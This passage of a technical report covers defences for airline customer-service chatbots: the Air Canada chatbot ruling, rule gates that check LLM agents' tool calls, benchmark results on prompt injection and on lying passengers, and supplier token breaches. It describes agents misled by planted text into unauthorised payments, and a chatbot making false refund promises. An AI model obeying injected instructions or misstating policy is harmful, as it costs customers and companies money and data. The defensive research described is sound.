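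Showing the record to the model helps, but a persistent passenger may argue that the record is out of date. It is safer for ordinary code outside the model to check the insurance field before a refund goes through. If the passenger has a receipt that contradicts the record, an employee can investigate. A claim of illness also needs an employee or a separate claims process, because the airline has no record to check it against.

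An airline should also record the chatbot's refusals in the booking. Otherwise, a passenger who is refused can start a new chat and try again as if for the first time, and staff will see only the attempt that worked.

### False promises and unauthorised actions

A chatbot can also cost an airline money without calling a tool. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused it.

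In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid for the flights and the C$979.48 they would have cost at the bereavement rate. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

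Air Canada's chatbot made a false promise but did not change a booking or pay a refund, so a check on a refund tool would not have prevented the loss. Moffatt was also honest, whereas CRAFT's simulated passengers lie to make the agent break the rules. The Moffatt decision does not establish that a passenger who lies may keep the money, and its reasoning would probably not help such a passenger much, since it depends on reasonable reliance.

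The two problems need different controls. To prevent false promises, the server can display approved wording on fares and refunds, as it does for dangerous-goods notices. A link to the correct page is not enough, because the tribunal saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

The tribunal's decision against Air Canada is a limited guide to other cases. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the relevant text, and an airline with stronger evidence might do better. The tribunal also didn't say whether the chatbot used an LLM.

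Later rulings outside aviation differ on whether companies are liable for what their AI systems say. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. A Chinese court of first instance sided with the developer of a chatbot that gave a user wrong information and promised him 100,000 yuan if it proved to be wrong. City News Service reports that the court did not treat the promise as a binding offer, because an AI system cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent.

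None of these rulings concerned a customer who had tricked a chatbot into acting. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a legal commentary, describes a closer case, though the case comes from an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026. According to the post, a business's chatbot invented an 80% discount, and the customer then placed an order worth more than £8,000. The commentary argues that a business should take responsibility for what its chatbot says. If the server sets the price, a customer can't buy a ticket at a discount the chatbot invented, but the airline may still be liable for the promise.

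## Checking every tool call against the airline's rules

τ-bench's simulated airline relies on the model to enforce its cancellation rules. A policy gate gives that job to ordinary code outside the model, which allows or refuses each tool call under fixed rules, using the airline's own records wherever it can. A passenger may still talk the model into requesting a cancellation, but the gate will refuse a request that breaks the rules.

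### A basic-economy cancellation, step by step

Suppose a passenger bought a basic-economy ticket three days ago without insurance. She tells the chatbot that she is insured and too ill to fly, and the model accepts her story. A gate that enforces τ-bench's cancellation rules would work like this:

1. The model proposes a call to "cancel booking" with her booking reference. The server holds the call instead of running it.
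2. The gate gathers the facts. It takes her identity from the signed-in session, the fare, booking time and insurance from the booking record, and the state of each flight from the flight-status system. It ignores anything the model has written.
3. The gate evaluates every rule attached to cancellations.
4. If they all pass, the server runs the cancellation and records it. Otherwise the gate refuses the call and returns an error naming the failed rule, so that the model can explain the refusal or suggest something else.

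The main rule in step 3 combines four grounds for cancelling:

may cancel = booked within 24 hours, or flight cancelled by the airline, or business class, or (insured and covered reason)

| Rule | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger may act on this booking | She is signed in and is the only traveller | Pass |
| No flight in the booking has left | The first flight is in nine days | Pass |
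| At least one ground for cancelling applies | Booked three days ago; flight operating; basic economy; no insurance | Fail |
| The passenger has confirmed this cancellation | She pressed "confirm" on a separate screen | Pass |

The gate refuses the call because one rule failed. Her illness makes no difference, since the record shows no insurance.

If she had booked 20 hours ago, the same gate would let her cancel, even with a basic-economy ticket. The policy's rule that "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" is about changing flights, not cancelling them. A developer who attached it to the cancellation tool would block passengers who are entitled to cancel.

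If an insured passenger asks to cancel because she is ill, the decision depends on her illness, which no airline record contains. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called FORGE whose airline rules take the reason for cancelling from the conversation. A passenger who lies about the reason would presumably pass that part of the check.

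### LeanGuard's admission formula

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, give an exact definition of when a gate should allow a call. Developers write LeanGuard's rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. A rule can be a permit, which marks an action as one the chatbot may take at all, a requirement, which must hold whenever it applies, or a prohibition, which blocks the action outright. The formula is:

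D(c) = allow ⇔ ⋁ p(c) ∧ ⋀ r(c) ∧ ⋀ ¬f(c) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

The gate bases its decision on c, which consists of the proposed call, the facts the gate has gathered and the history of earlier events. The letters p, r and f stand for the permits, requirements and prohibitions relevant to the call. The gate allows the call exactly when at least one permit holds (⋁), every requirement holds (⋀), no prohibition applies (¬ means "not"), and the gate could evaluate all of these without an error.

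In the cancellation example, a permit covers "cancel booking" because it is one of the chatbot's tools. The call still fails because it doesn't meet one of the four requirements in the table, and no permit can override an unmet requirement.

If the flight-status system doesn't respond, a badly written program could find no record that the flight has departed and let the passenger cancel. LeanGuard treats the missing response as an error and blocks the cancellation.

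Some rules depend on what happened earlier. LeanGuard has three operators for this:

- **Previous** requires that something was true at the preceding relevant event.
- **Once** requires that an event happened at some earlier point. For example, the chatbot must have looked up a booking before it changes it.
- **Since** requires that a condition has held without a break since an earlier event. An airline could use it to require that the passenger has stayed signed in since confirming.

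A developer can limit each operator to a period of time or to one booking. Without the booking limit, looking up the Oslo booking would satisfy a rule meant for the Rome booking.

LeanGuard also ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the records at that moment, and accepts it only once, so an approval to cancel one trip can't be used to cancel another. The gate records an approved call before running it. If the reservation system times out, the model therefore can't repeat a one-time refund while it's unclear whether the first attempt worked.

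Sankar and colleagues proved that the program evaluating the rules gives the answer the formula requires for every possible history. They did not prove that the rules match the airline's written policy, which would be much harder because the policy is in ordinary English. For the τ²-bench airline, a model drafted the rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, producing 14 rules in 288 lines of code.

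### Turning a written policy into rules

An airline with hundreds of pages of fare rules would like software to do more of this work. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a policy document into rules for a gate. It has four stages:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. An LLM matches each clause to conditions from a fixed list, such as "cabin is basic economy", and to the tools the rule should guard. It does this five times, and the compiler later drops any rule that most of the runs did not produce.
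3. Ordinary code checks whether each proposed rule can work with the tools that exist, then repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For the τ²-bench airline, the model proposed 79 candidate rules. The third stage repaired or rejected 37% of them for structural faults, and the compiler kept 10 after merging duplicates.

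The clearest fault was in a rule for the benchmark's online shop. The shop's policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until that was done. The rule therefore blocked the two tools the shop uses to authenticate customers, which look them up by email or by name and postcode, so no customer could have been authenticated. The compiler found the fault by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy it, and removed the two lookup tools from the blocked list.

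A larger commercial model wrote a rule requiring authentication before any of the 14 airline tools could run. The simulated airline has no authentication tool, so the rule would have blocked every call, but NOMOS dropped it on loading. Some other candidate rules would have required passengers to give formal approval before the chatbot could check a flight's status.

When Yu and colleagues switched off all these checks in a separate test, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules could not work. Putting model-written rules straight into a gate is therefore a bad idea, even if each rule looks sensible next to the policy sentence it came from.

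A rule can also be correctly structured but have the wrong meaning. For the benchmark's telephone company, the model turned the instruction "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended correctly. An airline that already runs a chatbot could test new rules against its own logs in the same way.

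### NOMOS on the simulated airline

Yu and colleagues ran the 50 airline tasks five times each, with and without the gate, using Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open-weight model. They counted violations with a separate set of 16 handwritten rules, because counting with the gate's own rules would have guaranteed a good result. The table covers calls to the six tools that change the airline's database.

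| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that ran | 353 | 116 |
| Calls that broke a rule | 234 (66.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Share that broke a rule if one "yes" covers several announced changes | 36.8% | 2.6% |
| Tasks completed, one try | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Estimated chance of completing a task in all of four tries | 21.2% | 34.4% |

The 66.3% depends on a strict reading of the confirmation rule, under which the passenger has to approve each change separately. If a passenger says "yes" to a list of two changes and the agent makes both, the second counts as a violation. Under the looser reading, the gate still cut the violation rate by a factor of 14.

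The number of calls also fell by two-thirds with the gate, from 353 to 116, but the number that followed the rules fell only from 119 to 113. This suggests that the gate didn't simply keep the agent from working. The gate refused 226 attempts, 61% of them because the passenger had not confirmed the change and 23% because the booking didn't qualify for cancellation.

The same rules had a less reassuring effect on Meta's Llama 3.3. The share of violating calls fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, but only 28 calls ran in 250 conversations with the rules in place, and rule-abiding calls fell from 54 to 26. Task completion still rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some tasks in τ²-bench require the agent to refuse and others require it to make a change. An agent that does almost nothing can therefore complete many tasks, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more passengers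 got the changes they were entitled to.

The gate also wrongly blocked some cabin changes on basic-economy tickets. The policy lets these passengers pay for a higher cabin on the same flights, but one function handles both cabin and flight changes, and the compiled rule blocked that function entirely. The researchers' hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so it was found by reviewing individual refusals, not by comparing the two sets of rules. Ten of the 234 violations were cabin changes that broke no other rule, and leaving them out lowers the original rate to 63.5%.

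Confirmation rules can frustrate honest passengers too. In one test conversation, the passenger approved a booking, but the call failed because of a formatting error. The agent corrected the call and retried it without asking for approval again. The gate blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the approval, and the agent transferred the passenger to a human. An airline could avoid some of these transfers by having the server automatically show the confirmation screen again.

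### LeanGuard's results and their cost

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five models from Alibaba's Qwen family on 278 airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Without a gate, the agents ran at least 33 forbidden calls that changed records, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, but they ran none with LeanGuard.

No forbidden calls ran because the gate blocks calls using the same rules that define them as forbidden. This result does show that the gate worked as intended in every conversation, but its effect on ordinary work is more informative. Task completion fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the gate only reported that a call had not run. When the gate also named the failed rule and gave a hint, completion was 70.9%, which is not a statistically significant drop from 72.7%. For the airline tasks alone, completion rose from 68.8% to 71.2%.

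The 33 calls are not directly comparable with NOMOS's 234 violations in 250 conversations. LeanGuard's researchers left out the most common violation in the NOMOS study, making a change without confirmation, because they could not tell from the old transcripts whether a customer had properly confirmed. When LeanGuard was running, it stopped 338 changes that lacked confirmation.

LeanGuard interfered with ordinary tasks much more when it was tested on DTap, a collection of simulated attacks. Agents completed 53.1% of ordinary tasks without the gate and only 12.5% with it. Direct attacks, in which the attacker types to the agent, succeeded 57.9% of the time without the gate and 5.9% with it. The success rate of indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8%.

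The researchers had set up LeanGuard so that agents could read the customer's records and public information, but had no permission to change anything and no way to obtain a confirmation. The gate therefore blocked every booking, whether an attacker or an honest traveller had requested it.

| DTap setting | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded, no gate | With LeanGuard |
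|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 66.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Customer service | 71.1% | 29.0% | 72.4% | 7.2% |
| Telephone company | 75.1% | 75.3% | 55.1% | 2.4% |
| All seven settings | 53.1% | 12.5% | 57.9% | 5.9% |

The telephone company's ordinary tasks rarely required changes, so the gate barely affected them. In travel, agents could complete 404 tasks only without the gate, and in 397 of these the first obstacle was that they lacked permission to write. About half of all failures came from a fault in the medical setting, where the gate refused to register patients. Excluding that setting, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3% with the gate.

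These figures describe a chatbot that can look things up but can't rebook flights or issue refunds. An airline could probably get much the same protection by disconnecting the tools that write to its systems. The travel result therefore can't show how well LeanGuard would tell honest changes from fraudulent ones if passengers could make changes.

### Rules against planted instructions

A gate can also stop planted text from controlling where money or data goes. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a page of rules for each of its four suites and compiled them with NOMOS. One banking rule allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before. Attacks succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the gate and in none with it. The agent still tried to use the attacker's account or password in 122 of the 288 guarded cases, but the gate blocked every attempt.

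The same kind of rule also blocks legitimate tasks when the user expects the agent to find the recipient. In AgentDojo's workplace-messaging suite, where users make requests such as sending a colleague's article to the team, completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. In the travel suite, where users mostly name what they want, completion fell only from 75.0% to 70.0%, while successful attacks fell from 10.0% to 3.6%. An airline chatbot should be closer to the travel suite, because the passenger usually names the flight and the booking record supplies the address. The rule would still cause problems for requests such as "forward this to whichever hotel is in my email".

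FORGE can express more detailed rules because it keeps a graph of which messages and tool results could have influenced each call. A rule can block an outgoing email if its contents depend on both a stranger's document and private data, even when several steps or agents separate them. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE in AgentDojo on an agent that already repeated the user's request after each tool result. Adding FORGE cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%, but ordinary task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5%.

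Progent's automatic version has a model write a new set of permissions for each request. When Yu and colleagues ran it on the banking suite, attacks succeeded in 5.6% of cases and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.8% under NOMOS. Most of the successful attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", where the user hadn't named an account and the permissions therefore couldn't limit the payment to a particular one.

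Like CaMeL, Progent's automatic version treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers an airline little protection from a dishonest passenger. In Sankar and colleagues' test on τ²-bench, forbidden calls took effect in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 2.0% with no guard, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Fixed code or a second model

In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, IBM researchers Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) proposed one of the earlier ways to compile an airline's policy into code. Their method turns policy documents into guard code for each tool, which runs before the tool does. They tested it on τ-bench's airline domain and called the results encouraging but preliminary. The method generates tests and rewrites the guard code until it passes them, so it can miss mistakes that the tests don't cover. NOMOS instead compares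 its rules with the list of tools to check whether the rules can function.

IBM's ToolGuard software is now available in Langflow, a program for building AI workflows. It stores the generated code for reuse, according to Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*. In a Langflow walkthrough, developers can read and edit the code before approving it.

*PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that ToolGuard's code doesn't have access to the chat history, so it can't check whether a passenger confirmed a change. PolicyGuard has a second model read the conversation before each call that changes data. An airline that records confirmations on a separate screen needs this less, because ordinary code can read that record.

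A second model can apply loosely worded policies that nobody has turned into code, but it also makes mistakes. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard on thousands of simulated tool calls. Using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they compared it with an agent that had only the policy in its prompt. The prompted agent ran forbidden calls in 14.8% of attack cases and rejected 8.8% of honest requests. The guard reduced these rates to 8.2% and 7.5%. On a second set of scenarios, it missed 7.9% of attacks and blocked 5.9% of honest requests.

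Those policies had simple conditions, such as a limit on a transfer, which ordinary code can check exactly if it has the data. Shang and colleagues, who work at Amazon's cloud business, recommend using such code where it exists. Code can check an airline's refund limit or 24-hour rule this way, but not whether "the passenger has given a reasonable explanation".

The table compares the approaches. The results come from different benchmarks and models, so they don't rank the systems.

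| Approach | Reported result | Delay | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's guard code | Encouraging preliminary results on τ-bench's airline | No model call | Regenerate, test and review the code when the policy changes |
| FORGE | τ²-bench airline tasks completed: 74.7% before, 81.5% after | Under a millisecond for a typical check | Maintain logic rules and the facts they need |
| NOMOS | Violating airline calls: 66.3% before, 2.6% after | About 3 millionths of a second per check | Recompile for each policy version; people prepare the list of conditions |
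| Progent, automatic version | AgentDojo banking attacks: 46.5% before, 5.6% after | Model calls during every task | No rulebook, but no fixed rules for staff to review either |
| AgentPolicyForge's trained guard | 8.2% of attacks missed, 7.5% of honest cases blocked | A model call for each tool call | Edit the policy text; new kinds of rule may need retraining |
| Second model in the style of PolicyGuard | Airline tasks completed: 47.2%, against 47.6% with NOMOS | Conversations 74% longer than with NOMOS | Maintain checklists; retest when the model changes |

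Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard for the last row, so PolicyGuard's makers might get better results. The average simulated conversation took 37.1 seconds with the second model and 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. Many passengers would accept the wait before a refund, but the airline would also pay for the extra model calls. When the second model was replaced with one that ran on the researchers' own machines, the system was significantly less reliable than NOMOS over repeated tries.

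FORGE produced a gain on average, but its effect varied by model. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the agent, airline task completion rose from 63.0% to 77.5%, but with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. A model that already follows the policy has less to gain from a gate in everyday use, though the gate still benefits the airline if someone manages to mislead the model.

Fixed code looks like a better choice than a second model for checking fare rules that depend on recorded facts. It gives the same answer however the passenger words the request, and staff can read the rule that produced a refusal. A second model makes most sense as an extra check on claims that code can't assess, where it can send a case to staff but not override the code.

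### What a gate lets through

#### Wrong or missing rules

A gate that checks tool calls enforces its rules even when they differ from the airline's policy. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model compiled 16 rules for the τ²-bench airline in one call. The rules passed 32 of 33 tests. In the test they failed, they would have let passengers pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the policy forbids.

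Missing rules are harder to notice than rules that wrongly refuse requests, because customers don't complain about refunds they shouldn't have received. NOMOS found candidate rules in only six of the eight sections of the airline policy. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement in the policy document has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the document. Someone who knows the fare rules should repeat this check whenever the fare rules change.

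#### False facts

If the booking record wrongly shows insurance, the gate will allow the cancellation. Attackers may also be able to create misleading records. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could send a bank customer an unrequested payment to appear in the payment history as a known contact. A rule that trusts known contacts would then allow payments to the attacker. AgentDojo's attacks couldn't create such records, so the tests did not measure this risk.

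At an airline, the equivalent weak points are fields that passengers, travel agencies or other models can fill in. A rule that checks for "manager approved" in free-text case notes would accept the fake approval from the complaint example. The rule should instead check for an approval record that only a manager's login can create.

#### Harmful replies

Gates check actions, so they don't stop a chatbot from giving false information in a reply, such as the Air Canada chatbot's promise about bereavement fares. In DTap, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, even though the gate allowed no calls that changed anything during those attacks. The 58 successful travel attacks all made the agent ask for personal details or payment credentials that it didn't need. In customer service, 40 attacks made the agent misstate company policy.

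Some agent systems also check the model's reply. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM agent that can replace the model's answer with a fixed template when the conversation matches a certain topic. An airline could use this for refund rules, although the template appears only if the software recognises the topic. Payment details are easier to protect, because the server can detect a request for a card number and show the official payment form instead.

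#### Permitted but unwanted actions

An action can follow every rule and still not be what the customer wanted. In 8 of NOMOS's 288 guarded banking attacks, the attacker's text prompted the agent to send money to someone the customer had paid before, which the rule allowed. With Llama 3.3 as the agent, one attack led to four payments of $10,000 each to a known recipient, although the customer had only asked a question.

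If a passenger has two refundable trips, a check against the airline's rules could allow a misled chatbot to cancel the wrong one. The confirmation screen is the main protection, but it works only if the passenger reads it.

A series of permitted calls can also produce a result the airline would not have approved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that pass every individual check but still break the overall policy. For example, a passenger could split a claim into several refunds, each below the $300 threshold for staff approval. The upgrade-and-cancel loophole in τ-bench's rules works similarly.

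A gate that keeps a record of earlier tool calls can stop both, but only if someone has written a rule for each. The airline could add up refunds over a month, or refuse to refund the original fare if the passenger bought a non-refundable ticket and then upgraded it. Staff are more likely to think of such rules if they review the calls the gate allowed as well as those it refused.

#### Calls that bypass the gate

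The gate also has to check every request to the reservation system, because a script like the one in the business bank's chat would bypass a gate that checks only the model's calls. If the airline puts the fare rules in the reservation service itself, or in a gateway directly in front of it, the same checks cover the chat, the website and the app.

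## Chatbot suppliers, stored credentials and containing a breach

An attacker may be able to get an airline's customer records without using its chatbot. Airlines often buy the chatbot from a supplier, whose servers hold credentials for the airline's systems, such as a token for opening complaints on the customer-service platform. Anyone who copies the token can log in to that platform directly, bypassing the content filter and any policy gate in the chat software. The supplier may also store chat transcripts containing passengers' booking references, phone numbers and sometimes medical reasons for missing a flight.

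### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025 an intruder used stolen tokens in this way against customers of Drift, a website chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Many of them had connected Drift to Salesforce, a platform that stores customer details and support cases. Drift kept an OAuth token for each connection.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing program code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept secrets for running its software in GitHub, so a break-in there also put its cloud systems at risk. Customers who approved Drift had made their own security depend on Salesloft's cloud, probably without realising it.

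Google's investigators report that the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, including support cases and user details, from 8 August until at least 18 August. The intruder then searched the data for passwords and access keys to other systems (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The intruder also used tokens for a related product, Drift Email, to access a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes.

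Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Google revoked the Drift Email tokens after it confirmed on 28 August that the intruder had used them. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which work like long-lived passwords for programs, had to revoke each key themselves. Salesloft took the whole chatbot offline from 5 to 16 September. In March 2026 it announced that it would gradually retire Drift, according to Demand Gen Report's *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration* (2026).

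The intruder therefore exploited the chatbot's access rather than manipulating it through conversation. Neither Google nor Salesloft describes any prompt injection, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

### Three minutes at Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed account of its losses. The intruder logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records, studying how support staff handled cases and checking how many requests the system would accept. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare's staff reconstructed the theft from other logs.

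Cloudflare learned on 23 August that it was affected. This was six days after the export and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens. Elastic, a software company that also used Drift, received no notification but investigated anyway. It found that its Salesforce data was untouched but the breach had exposed one mailbox.

The stolen cases contained 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens. Cloudflare doesn't ask customers to send such credentials, but some had pasted them into support messages. Cloudflare replaced all 104 and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

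When passengers paste booking confirmations into complaints, someone who steals the complaint archive could use the details in those confirmations to open the bookings for upcoming trips.

### What airline service records reveal

Two airline breaches in 2025 show how much customer-service platforms hold, although neither is known to have involved a chatbot.

Australia's privacy regulator, the OAIC, reports that on Saturday 28 June, the thief in the Qantas breach posed as "Qantas IT help" in a phone call to an agent at an overseas contact centre run by another company. The caller talked the agent through steps that supposedly closed a support ticket but actually connected the agent's account on the customer-service platform to the caller's data-extraction tool.

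The tool copied about 5.67 million customer records. Around 4 million held names, phone numbers, email addresses and frequent-flyer details, including points balances. The other 1.7 million or so also held details such as dates of birth, meal preferences, or the hotel where the airline had delivered a lost bag. The platform stored no card or passport details. In October 2025 Qantas said someone had released stolen data online, and it obtained a court injunction against anyone accessing or sharing it, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

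The regulator closed its preliminary inquiries in 2026 without opening a formal investigation. It found no sign that Qantas had failed to take reasonable steps, but it stressed that this was not a final finding, and customers' complaints to it continue. Qantas had restricted agents' access by role, but this didn't help because the platform's default settings let an ordinary user connect an outside application, which then had that user's access. The platform's supplier has since changed that setting for all its customers.

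Air France and KLM detected unusual activity on an outside platform used by their contact centres in the week of 28 July, according to ITPro's *Air France and KLM confirm customer data stolen in third-party breach* (2025). KLM's email to passengers, quoted by the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, listed the affected data as names, contact details, loyalty numbers, the subject lines of service requests and remarks by the airline's agents. KLM did not say how many customers were affected (The Daily Herald's *KLM confirms customer data leak, blames 3rd-party service provider*).

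The airlines' statements do not mention a chatbot. The Air France–KLM intrusion came before the earliest date Google gives for the Drift thefts, although Bloomberg Law's *Air France Customers Drop Lawsuit Over Salesforce Data Breach* (2025) identifies Salesforce as the supplier, which might suggest a link to Drift.

Fraudsters can use agents' remarks and complaint subjects to sound genuine. A caller who knows a passenger's loyalty number and that the passenger asked for a refund last Tuesday can plausibly ask for bank details "to complete the payment". A chatbot that opens complaints adds to these records every day, often in more detail than an agent would type.

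### Limiting what a stolen credential can do

An airline can't stop every break-in at a supplier, but it decides what the supplier's credentials give access to. A chatbot that only files complaints needs permission to create cases, but not to read existing ones. Flight changes, refunds and vouchers should each have a separate credential, so that someone who steals one can't use it for the other tasks. However, if the supplier stores all the credentials in the same place, one break-in may still expose them all.

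Short token lifetimes help contain a breach. OAuth commonly uses an access token to open the data and a refresh token to obtain new access tokens. A ten-minute expiry on the access token gives little protection if a thief can also copy a refresh token that lasts for months. It is safer to keep refresh tokens on the airline's servers and send the supplier only the access token for the current conversation.

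Cloudflare now changes the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week. The intruder first logged in about four and a half days before the main export, so a weekly change at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling between the two. Even then, an intruder who was still inside the supplier's systems could have copied the new secret. Changing secrets on any practical schedule would not have interrupted the export once it had begun, because it took only three minutes.

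Customers can also restrict the network addresses from which a token works. Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of addresses. The intruder used rented cloud servers and Tor, a network that hides a user's location. A Salesforce account that accepted Drift's token only from Drift's addresses would have refused the intruder's logins. An intruder who could send requests from inside the supplier's own cloud might still have got through, so the restriction can't replace narrow permissions.

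#### Keeping less data

Qantas's policy is to keep customer records on its service platform for up to seven years after the last contact, and longer for some customers, such as loyalty members. The regulator considered seven years standard practice. An airline may need the outcome of a complaint for that long, but it rarely needs every word of the chat. At 40,000 queries a day, the figure Microsoft gives for Air India, seven years of transcripts would contain about 102 million queries, compared with 3.6 million for 90 days. An airline could delete most transcripts after 90 days and keep those it needs for open disputes.

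Card numbers shouldn't enter the chat transcript. PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard, applies to systems that store, process or transmit card numbers, so if the chat accepts them, its server, logs and supplier may all have to meet the standard. A separate payment form run by the payment company avoids most of these requirements.

Before saving a message, the server should remove any card number the passenger has typed, as it should with passport numbers. Card numbers end in a check digit calculated from the other digits, which makes them easier to recognise, but about one in ten random numbers of the same length also passes the check. The server should therefore look at the opening digits too, or it will sometimes delete a reference number that the passenger needs.

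#### Auditing the supplier

Qantas had audited its contact-centre company, including on site in 2025, and its contract required a recognised security standard. These measures may have prevented other attacks, but they didn't reveal that an agent could connect an outside application. An airline should therefore test particular failures as well as collect certificates. For a chatbot supplier, it could ask:

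- Where are our tokens, and which employees and programs can read them?
- Could someone with access to your code get from there to the tokens?
- Can we revoke every credential ourselves, at any hour?
- Which other companies receive our passengers' messages?

The companies that process customer data for a chatbot supplier can change after the airline signs the contract. In March 2026, Salesloft added Ada, which also supplies chatbots to Malaysia Airlines and Cebu Pacific, to its list of such companies. Each added company is another place where a breach could begin, though the change doesn't suggest a weakness at Ada.

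The contract should also set a deadline, in hours, for the supplier to report a suspected breach. EU law generally gives an airline 72 hours to notify the regulator after it learns of a personal-data breach, and the airline needs information from the supplier to do so. Both companies also need a monitored address for warnings from outsiders. Eurostar, for example, took seven weeks to find a researcher's report.

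### The first hour of a suspected compromise

Suppose an airline uses the twelve tools described earlier, and its chatbot supplier holds delegated tokens for passengers who are chatting. At 14:00 an alert shows that someone has used several of these tokens from an unfamiliar network address. The airline doesn't yet know whether the intruder has access to one server or the supplier's whole system. The times and numbers in this example are invented.

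1. **14:00 to 14:05: disable the write tools.** The engineer on duty turns on a block in the gateway in front of the reservation system. It refuses every flight change, cancellation, contact change and refund that uses the chatbot's credentials. A similar block stops vouchers. Changing the system prompt would not be enough, because the intruder may not be using the model. Passengers can still make changes on the website and in the app, which use other credentials.
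2. **14:05 to 14:15: revoke the tokens.** The engineer cancels the refresh tokens and the secret that identifies the chatbot, so that the intruder can't obtain new tokens, and then the access tokens. Some systems accept a signed token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. The gateway therefore also rejects every token issued to the chatbot before 14:15. The airline does all this on its own side and doesn't wait for the supplier.
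3. **14:15 to 14:20: keep the help function running.** The chat switches to a version that explains baggage and check-in rules but has no account access. If the intruder may have altered the supplier's code, as happened in the breach at Delta's chat supplier, even this version is unsafe. The airline then removes the supplier's script from its pages and displays ordinary help articles.
4. **14:20 to 14:40: reconstruct the tool calls.** Staff copy the logs to storage that the chatbot's credentials can't reach. They list every change made through those credentials, starting well before the alert, and match each one to a conversation and a passenger's confirmation. Of 620 changes, 583 match and 37 don't.
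5. **14:40 to 15:00: start reversing the damage.** Staff put the 37 changes in order of departure time and deal first with passengers who are about to travel. They block refunds on any booking whose contact details changed.

Matching tool calls to conversations works well for detecting stolen tokens, because an intruder who bypasses the chat leaves calls with no conversation. It works less well for prompt injection, because the call belongs to a real conversation and the passenger may even have confirmed it. For these calls, staff have to check what text the model received beforehand and look for other conversations that included the document with the injected instructions.

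How much they can restore depends on the kind of change.

| Unauthorised change | How to reverse it | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| New email address or phone number | Restore the old one and notify the passenger there | Codes and messages already sent to the thief |
| New seat | Restore the old seat if it is free | The original seat |
| Cancelled or changed flight | Reinstate the booking, if necessary on another flight | Space on a full flight |
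| Refund | Stop the payment if it hasn't left | Money already paid out |
| Voucher | Cancel its code | Any value already spent |

Staff should restore only the fields that the suspicious call changed. If a thief replaced an email address at 13:10 and the passenger changed her flight at 13:40, restoring the whole booking from a 13:00 copy would also undo the passenger's change.

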